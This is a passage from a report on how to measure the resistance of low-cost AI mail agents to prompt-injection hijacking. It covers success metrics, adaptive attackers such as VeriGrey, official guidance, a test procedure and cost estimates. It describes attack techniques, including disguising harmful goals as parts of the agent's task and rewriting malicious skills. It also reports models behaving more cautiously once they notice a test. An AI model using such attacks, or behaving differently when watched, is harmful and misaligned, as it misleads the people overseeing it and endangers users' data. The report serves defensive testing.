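Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs, but repeating one attack shows only how well a model resists that attack. Llama-3-8B resisted the plain order 100 times out of 100, which puts the upper bound on that attack's success rate at 3%, but it obeyed both other attacks every time. In 12 of the 15 combinations, the rate after 100 runs was still exactly 0% or 100%. A firm that can do 300 runs will usually find more weaknesses with 300 different attacks than with three attacks repeated 100 times. Repeats are more useful afterwards, to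 find out how often a successful attack works.

The 4-billion-parameter model did as badly as the 70-billion-parameter one, while two models of intermediate size resisted the plain order. The study has one model per size, and the models also differ in family and training, so the results support no more than Dorzhiev's conclusion that size alone doesn't make a model resistant.

### What counts as a success

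A person or a program has to decide whether each attack worked. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 harmful requests to each of seven downloadable models and judged the responses in two ways. The main judge was a language model, Phi-4, which labelled each response as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. The other was a program that counted a response as a refusal if it was very short or contained a phrase from a fixed list, and as a successful jailbreak otherwise.

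| Model | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only | Successful according to the phrase list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 8.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8% | 1.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 1.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 26.0% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 20.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 0.4% | 40.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2% | 1.6% | 16.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B was the second most resistant model according to the main judge and the least resistant according to the phrase list. Much of this difference arose because the list recognised phrases like "I can't" only with a straight apostrophe, and Llama-3.1-8B often used a curly one. At least 49 of the model's 102 responses that the list counted as jailbreaks were refusals.

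The main judge isn't reliable enough to settle the ranking either. Niloy and Rahaman have not checked its labels against human ones, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm. They also decided to count partly harmful answers only after seeing the judge's results. If only harmful answers count, the average across all models drops from 29.1% to 2.6%, and Phi-4, which was in effect judging its own answers, goes from third best to second worst. This second ranking is also weak because it rests on a handful of responses per model.

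Larger models tended to do better in this study, but the correlation between size and the main measure of attack success was −0.64, which isn't statistically significant. Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size doesn't predict resistance. However, with seven models a correlation has to reach about −0.79 to be significant, so the study could easily miss a real effect. The study also tested jailbreaks, whereas the firm is worried about hijacking.

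Results also depend on the judge in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions. A language model classified 19.6% of attacks as successful, while a program with fixed rules classified 15.4% as successful. The gap was far larger for ordinary work. Without any attack, GPT-4o mini completed 77.5% of its tasks according to the language model and 37.5% according to the program.

Attacks on this benchmark succeeded only 3.2% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the researchers warn against treating this as evidence of resistance, because a spending limit cut the model's runs short. Among OpenAI's models, attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time against GPT-5-Nano, 12.6% against GPT-5.4 and 26.3% against GPT-5. GPT-5-Nano, the small model, had the lowest rate of the three, but the differences could partly reflect how well each model could carry out the attacker's task.

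Most of these problems are easier to avoid with a mail agent. The mail server's log shows whether a client statement left the firm, whatever the agent wrote about it. Before seeing any results, the firm still has to decide whether an unsent draft or the wrong attachment counts as a success.

Test results also depend on the length of the conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested leading models at Cisco with single messages and with longer conversations, and the models ranked differently in the two tests. A single-message test fits an attacker who can email the firm's agent only once, but it may not show which model best resists an attacker who can write back.

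### Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

Many tests send the same stored attacks to every model. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they tend to overstate safety. The attacks were often written for older models, and developers may have trained newer models on them. The tests also don't show how a model would respond to a real attacker, who can change an attack when it fails.

The US standards agency NIST tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that it resisted earlier hijacking attacks much better than the old version had. When the testers developed new attacks specifically for the upgraded version, those attacks succeeded far more often.

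Dorzhiev's robot study shows how an average over fixed attacks can mislead even when the set is varied. A filter stopped every attack it had rules for. Dorzhiev then tried 19 disguised attacks, 30 times each, and 58 of the 570 attempts succeeded, or 10.2%. But all 58 came from two of the 19 attacks, one of which worked 30 times out of 30 and the other 28. An attacker who tried all 19 would soon find these two and use nothing else, so the success rate to plan for is close to 100%. (An earlier run had given 52.6% because it used a simplified copy of the filter, which is a good reason to test the software that will actually run.)

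In *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026), a technology consultant describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent in which all 720 attempts failed, and a later targeted attack by a researcher that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. The 720 failures give an upper bound of 0.4% on the attack success rate, or 4% if each of the 72 scenarios counts only once. Both bounds are correct for the attacks in the commissioned test, but they don't cover the researcher's attack.

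*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method from a study of 14 models that is both adaptive and "isolated-variable". These are hard to combine because an attacker that adapts to each model uses different attacks on each one, so a difference in results may come from the attacker's luck. Keeping everything else constant, including the task, the tools and the number of attempts, makes the comparison fairer without going back to stored attacks. Salbego founded ClawSecure, which sells security for AI agents and so benefits when agents do badly in tests.

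An adaptive attack can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist planted instructions, reports attacking its models with PISmith, the program that had broken Meta-SecAlign. PISmith learns by reinforcement, so it needs an occasional success to learn from, and against most of the models it never had one. The paper does not count this in the models' favour, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". A buyer can ask whether the same attacker, with the same budget, breaks a model known to be weak. If it can't, its failure against a stronger model is little evidence of resistance.

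An attacker may also be more effective against some models because its methods were developed on similar ones. Gray Swan's program Shade learned its attacks on Claude models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Shade's results for another model and advises caution in comparing models for this reason. A low success rate against GPT-6 Luna, for example, might mean that Luna resists manipulation well, or only that Shade's attacks are better suited to Claude.

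### When the model notices the test

This report has so far assumed that an agent treats a test email as it would a real one. Anthropic found that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, often wrote during safety tests that it was probably being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and buyers of cheap models can't assume that only flagships have it. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, it will do better in the test than in use.

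Fiu also detected this, writing in its memory after about 500 emails that the volume pointed to "a coordinated security exercise". Some people had emailed to congratulate it on reaching the top of a popular news site. Irarrázaval also found that when the first few emails in a batch were obvious attacks, Fiu treated the rest more cautiously. He then changed the setup so that Fiu handled each email in a fresh context. The accounting firm would have the same problem if it ran its 300 attacks in a single session, because on a normal day the agent would receive one hostile message among hundreds of harmless ones.

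If Haiku suspects a test because an email looks like an attack, the same suspicion will protect the firm in real use, so it doesn't invalidate the result. The result is misleading if the suspicion comes from the setting, such as a mailbox with five messages or a client called Example Ltd, because those clues won't be there in real use. The model's remarks don't always show which clue it used, and a model running without reasoning may react to a clue without mentioning it.

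The firm could measure the effect by running the same attacks in a realistic copy of its mailbox and in an obviously artificial one. If the agent resists better in the artificial one, that test overstates its resistance. An artificial test could also understate resistance, since a model that responds as if the test were a game might hand over a fake secret but protect a real one.

### What a clean result supports

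Three hundred varied attacks on this agent failed, which rules out a success rate of 52% for attacks of that kind. Someone who shares OpenClaw's view that small models shouldn't read strangers' mail can therefore accept that this agent isn't as weak as Qwen3-4B or the four models in the ICML study. The result doesn't show that the agent is safe enough to handle payments, where one successful attack in a thousand might be too many. The same standard applies to the expensive model that OpenClaw would recommend instead. If nobody has tested that model in the firm's configuration, the firm has no upper bound on how often attacks against it would succeed.

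A clean test result fits the view that training decides resistance, but it doesn't show that training was the cause, whereas the before-and-after comparison by He and colleagues did. A clean result is the strongest evidence of resistance when the attacks are new, the attacker adapts, and the agent still finishes its ordinary work.

Those who rely on limits around the model should change very little. They expect some attack to succeed eventually, and an upper bound of 1% or even 0.05% on the attack success rate is consistent with that. Their safeguards need different evidence. None of 13,935 attacks got past CapLite, which gives an upper bound of about 0.02%, but its design is a better reason to trust it. Testing such a system mainly checks whether the programmers built what they designed. One successful attack would reveal a mistake to fix, like the domain list that let files out of Cowork,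 but many failed attacks would add little to a careful reading of the code.

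## Which checks should come before deployment

The accounting firm could rely on the model's developer to check its mail agent, have its own staff check it, or pay an outside assessor.

The developer's system card is free to read, and developers can test with attackers that few customers could build, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red. But the card covers only the settings the developer chose, and a developer such as Anthropic doesn't know which tools the deploying firm has connected or what the firm's system prompt contains.

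The firm's own staff can test the exact configuration it will deploy, but they may be bad at writing attacks, and the manager who wants to launch the agent quickly may also judge the results. An independent assessor has no stake in the launch date and has probably attacked more agents. However, assessors cost more, and some also sell security products, so they benefit when an agent looks weak.

The firm can sensibly use the card to choose a model, then use its own tests to decide whether to deploy it. An assessor is worth paying for when one mistake would be very expensive, for instance if the agent could pay suppliers.

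### What official bodies ask for

The most specific official advice on hijacking tests is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It advises testers to adapt their attacks to the model, repeat them, and report each harmful action separately. When CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack success rate rose from 11% to 81%. They developed the attacks on some tasks and tested them on others, so the attacks did not depend on knowing the exact task.

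CAISI also tested attacks with five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt, and 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. These averages are a poor measure of the danger because the goals differed in severity and attackers achieved some far more often than others. The model dates from 2024 and the rates are out of date, but the reasons for testing this way still hold.

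CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks people developed against resistant models in the late-2025 competition were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A firm that collects ready-made attacks should therefore look for ones that have worked on a resistant model.

Most other guidance is more general. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. The list helps a firm decide what to test for, such as whether prompt injection can leak information or trigger unauthorised commands, but it doesn't set a pass mark. In January, CAISI (2026) was still asking the public how to measure and improve the security of agents. NIST (2026) has published a draft classification of attacks on agents, which is open for comment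 until 18 December.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends giving agents only the access they need and attacking the controls around them before deployment. (The US government now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.) The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They deal with agents that break their limits without being told to, so they do not treat a planted instruction as the primary cause of an incident.

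European law is stricter but covers fewer systems. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting weaknesses. It sets no maximum success rate for attacks and leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

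Whether Article 15 applies depends on what the system is for, not on the model's size or price. It would cover a very cheap model used to rank job applicants, but probably not GPT-6 Astra used to sort an accountant's mail.

### Whether official tests reach cheap models

The US government also tests some models before release, under a voluntary framework that the White House finalised in August 2026. This probably does little for buyers of cheap models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework examines how well advanced models can hack. Haiku 5.5 is weak at hacking, so officials are unlikely to prioritise it. Even if they did test it, they would measure how much harm it could do in the hands of a hacker, and a model that cannot hack could still be manipulated into forwarding client statements to a stranger.

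The public can't check which models the government has tested. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. CAISI previously published results on developers of low-priced models. It found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading US ones, and got DeepSeek's models to send phishing emails and run malware. For now, buyers of Haiku or Luna have to rely on the developer's figures and their own tests.

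### VeriGrey, a tester that watches the tool calls

A firm without expert attackers can automate much of the work. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adapts fuzzing, which finds bugs in ordinary software by running it on randomly changed inputs. The best fuzzers detect when an input makes the program run code that no earlier input had reached. They keep that input and change it further, because the newly reached code may contain new bugs.

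This signal doesn't work for agents, which run much the same code whether they file a message or leak it. VeriGrey instead records which tools the agent calls, and in what order:

1. The tester adds a short piece of code to each tool that logs its name and arguments at every call.
2. VeriGrey writes one attack message for each harmful goal, using a standard template, and runs the agent on each.
3. It picks a message from its collection and decides how many variants to make. The message earns one variant for calling a tool that no earlier attack had triggered, one for a new step from one tool to another, and one for a new overall sequence.
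4. A language model writes the variants. It receives the harmful goal, the agent's ordinary task, the old message and the tool calls that followed, and it tries to make the harmful goal look like a necessary part of the ordinary task.
5. VeriGrey runs the agent on each variant and saves those that succeed. If a variant fails but produces a new sequence of calls, it joins the collection.
6. The last three steps repeat until VeriGrey has reached every goal or used up its runs.

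The log shows which failed attacks came close, for example when the agent tried to send a file but picked the wrong tool.

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, with up to 100 runs per task. With GPT-4.1, it reached 70.7% of the harmful goals at least once, while a simpler tool that ignored the tool calls and changed messages without reference to the task reached 37.7%. On the low-cost Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 47.4% and 36.8%. (The researchers built the simpler tool themselves, because the code for the system it imitates was not public.)

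Tying the attack to the agent's task helped VeriGrey most. Without that link, VeriGrey reached 44.0% of the goals on GPT-4.1, compared with 59.6% without feedback from the tool calls. Feedback mattered more for goals that take many steps, where it raised the success rate from 21.6% to 43.3%. It might help less against a mail agent with three tools, which has fewer possible sequences of tool calls.

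VeriGrey also gives a very different picture of some defences. The table shows results for GPT-4.1 on about a third of the tasks.

| Defence | Goals VeriGrey reached | Goals the simpler tool reached | Ordinary tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 41.2% | 85.0% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 65.2% | 17.4% | 86.5% |
| Mark tool results as data | 67.6% | 36.4% | 81.0% |
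| Filter that looks for injections | 21.6% | 5.2% | 50.4% |
| Choose the allowed tools before starting | 17.4% | 12.8% | 81.7% |

Repeating the user's request stopped more than half of the simpler testing tool's attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but very few of VeriGrey's. A firm that tested with only the simpler tool would therefore overestimate this defense. Limiting which tools the model could use worked against both sets of attacks and hardly affected ordinary tasks.

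The researchers then tried OpenClaw with ten malicious "skills", add-ons that combine a script with written instructions for the agent. Originally, only one of the ten worked on any of the three models tested. After VeriGrey rewrote them, using at most 20 runs each, all ten worked on Kimi K2.5, nine on Claude Opus 4.6 and eight on GPT-5.2. Fiu, the assistant that withstood 6,000 hostile emails, also ran on OpenClaw with Opus 4.6. The results don't contradict each other, because an agent has more reason to obey an add-on that its owner installed than a stranger's email. But they do show that resisting attacks through one channel is little evidence that an agent will resist them through another.

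VeriGrey's success rates shouldn't be used to rank models. In the AgentDojo tests, the same model wrote the attacks and ran the agent, so Gemini 2.5 Flash may have looked resistant partly because it was a weak attacker. A firm that tests a cheap agent this way should have a stronger model write the attacks. The rates also count a goal as reached if VeriGrey reached it at least once in up to 100 runs, so they don't show how often a single attempt succeeds.

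### Reliability profiles for banks

VeriGrey looks for weaknesses but doesn't include guidance on what a firm should do with the results. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard document that would record what an agent may do and how well it has been checked. The proposal is a working draft from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. It is partly a response to a gap in US supervision, because the federal banking agencies left AI agents out of their guidance on model risk in April 2026.

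Each profile makes a claim about one deployed agent, rather than about a model or product. For a deployment *D*, the scope of the claim is

*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*)

*T* is the agent's degree of autonomy. *O* is its setting, including the task, data, customers and country. *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and *C* is the set of controls around it. *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ count as one axis, so there are four axes in total. The full profile adds the evidence, the minimum results required, the period for which the claim holds, and who signed it.

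The autonomy scale has five tiers, plus a label for agents that nobody has properly described. The mailbox examples below are not from the draft.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over when it can't continue | In the mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Only reads or suggests | The person is already doing the work | Suggests a folder |
| T1 | Takes single actions on request | The person | Files one message when told to |
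| T2 | Does a whole task, but a person approves every important action | The person | Sorts the inbox and asks before forwarding anything |
| T3 | Does a whole task and asks when unsure | The person, once asked | Sorts and forwards, but asks about odd messages |
| T4 | Works without approval inside limits that software enforces | The software, which puts the agent in a safe state | Sorts mail and can forward it only to the bookkeeper |
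| U | Unknown, because nobody has specified the limits or the fallback | Nobody in particular | Can forward mail to any address |

The firm's original mail agent, which could forward anything to anyone, would get a U. Restricting the forwarding tool could move it to T4. An agent at T4 is more autonomous than one at T2 or T3, but it may well be safer because its protection does not depend on a person paying attention.

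An agent's tier depends on what people do in practice. If the settings require approval but the log shows that employees approve everything within seconds, the agent counts as T3, not T2. To see how many employees notice errors, the researchers suggest occasionally inserting a wrong but harmless proposal and having the software block it if someone approves it.

The draft sorts actions into twelve classes, from reading data to creating other agents, ordered mostly by how hard they are to undo. Filing a message is reversible, emailing an outsider is hard to reverse, and paying money is irreversible. The draft also lists 52 uses in finance and 55 controls.

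At Level 1, the institution compiles a profile from its documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3 an independent assessor runs the same tests. Each axis gets its own level, and the profile takes the lowest of them, so a bank can't use well-tested actions to hide untested controls. A separate label marks agents that an assessor has tested in a shared environment with hidden, changing scenarios, and only those results allow comparisons between institutions.

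The draft's main weakness for the mail agent is its scope. It recommends tests with hostile inputs and hidden instructions but leaves the adequacy of cybersecurity to other frameworks, so a profile does not certify that an agent resists hijacking. The draft also sets no maximum attack success rate, and it lists how many times to repeat a test as an open question.

The researchers raise several other objections. A profile describes an agent at one moment, and the agent may change the next day. At Levels 1 and 2, institutions assess themselves and have reasons to choose a flattering tier. Level 3 needs rules about who counts as independent, and those rules don't exist yet. Institutions could use logs of how employees approve actions to punish those employees. Some institutions with old systems may not be able to list every tool that an agent can reach.

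The proposal is also untried. The next step is to find out whether two institutions would describe the same agent the same way, and whether profiles cost too much to produce. The accounting firm can still borrow the tiers, the list of forbidden actions and the practice of recording what would void the result.

### A procedure for the mailbox agent

1. **Fix the configuration.** The firm records every field of the behaviour profile and freezes it for the length of the test. If the provider offers a dated snapshot, the firm uses it instead of an alias.
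2. **List the harmful actions.** Starting from the tools rather than from imagined attacks, the firm asks what each tool could do in a stranger's hands. The forwarding tool could send out client statements, and the filing tool could hide a complaint in the wrong folder.
3. **Set an acceptable success rate for each action.** The firm does this before it sees any results, because it is tempting to accept whatever rate the agent achieves.
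4. **Test normal work.** Several hundred old messages, with the names changed, show whether the agent files mail correctly. Some should be harmless messages that look suspicious, and in some runs the mail server should fail or return outdated data. If the agent does badly here, the firm can stop before paying for attacks.
5. **Run fixed attacks.** A varied set that has beaten resistant models serves as a cheap first screen. Failing it rules the agent out, but passing it only earns the agent a harder test.
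6. **Run adaptive attacks.** A person or a program such as VeriGrey develops attacks on half of the mailbox tasks and then tries them on the other half. The firm repeats the attacks that work and counts successes for each harmful action separately.
7. **Assume the attacker has won.** The firm replaces the model with a short script that makes every harmful tool call directly, such as forwarding statements to an outside address or to an attacker's account at a permitted service. The limits should block all of them. This test needs no language model, and one success means there is a mistake to fix.
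8. **Decide action by action.** If the measured rate, including its upper bound, is below the acceptable one, the agent may keep the ability. Otherwise the firm removes the tool, narrows it or requires approval.

The seventh step is easy to forget because it doesn't test the model. It would have caught the flaw in Cowork's list of permitted domains.

### How many hijacks are acceptable

Suppose the firm handles mail for many clients and receives 10,000 messages a day, one in 1,000 of them hostile. If 3% of hostile messages succeed, the expected number of hijacks is

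10,000 × 0.001 × 0.03 = 0.3 a day, or about two a week.

A rate that sounds low in a system card can thus mean more than 100 hijacks a year. The firm receives about 3,650 hostile messages a year, so if it can tolerate *L* incidents of a given kind a year, the highest acceptable success rate is *L*/3,650. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, it would need to run about 3 × 3,650/*L* independent attacks, and all of them would have to fail.

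| Harmful action | Incidents the firm would tolerate | Highest acceptable success rate | Failed attacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message goes into the wrong folder | 100 a year | 2.7% | 110 |
| A fake invoice reaches the bookkeeper, who checks it | 12 a year | 0.33% | 910 |
| Client statements leave the firm | One in ten years | 0.003% | 110,000 |

The firm can easily run 110 attacks and could run 910 with some effort, but nobody can write 110,000 attacks that really differ from one another. So no realistic test could justify letting a model, cheap or expensive, send client statements to any destination. The firm has to rely on a software limit on where statements can go, and a good test result can only add reassurance.

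The share of hostile messages is the least certain number in this calculation. The firm can estimate it by reading a sample of its mail, but if the true share is ten times the estimate, every acceptable rate falls to a tenth. Hijacks also come in clusters, because someone who finds a message that works will send it again. An average of two a week could mean none for months and then a hundred in one morning. A daily cap on forwarded messages would limit such a burst.

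### What the tests cost

If each trial uses 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, 10,000 trials on Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna would cost $20 for input and $5 for output, or $25 in total. That would pay for 100 VeriGrey campaigns of 100 runs each. The same trials on GPT-6 Astra would cost $2,500, so a firm with a cheap model can afford to test it much more thoroughly.

The attacker model costs more to run than the target. If Astra writes a new message for each trial, reading 5,000 tokens and producing 500, it adds $750. Human review costs even more. The mail server's log can be used to detect harmful actions automatically, but someone should still read the successful attacks and a sample of the failed ones. At four minutes each, 300 transcripts take 20 hours to read, which costs $1,200 at $60 an hour. The total is then about $2,000, and the target model accounts for little more than 1%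 of it. Without the log, a person would have to read all 10,000 transcripts, at a cost of $40,000.

These figures don't include the work of building a realistic copy of the mailbox, which may well take longer than the tests. The firm can reuse the copy for every later version.

### When to test again

In the reliability profiles that Hsu and colleagues give as examples, a result lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. They leave open which changes need a complete retest. For the mail agent, a reasonable division would be:

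| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, compressed copy or hosting service | Normal work and all attacks |
| New system prompt or reasoning setting | Normal work and all attacks |
| New tool, permission or allowed recipient | Everything, starting with the list of harmful actions |
| New route for outside text, such as attachments | Attacks through that route |
| Changed filter | Normal work and adaptive attacks on the complete system |
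| Changed limit or approval rule | The test that assumes the attacker has won |
| Employees approve nearly everything within seconds | The test with deliberately wrong proposals |
| A real hijack or a near miss | Variants of that attack, and the limits that should have stopped it |

Providers can also change a service without notice, so the firm needs some scheduled checks. A hundred fixed attacks on a cheap model cost 25 cents, so the firm could run them every night. The full test, with an adaptive attacker and human review, would cost about $24,000 a year if run monthly. Running it quarterly and after each major change is easier to justify for an agent that can only file messages and forward invoices to one address.
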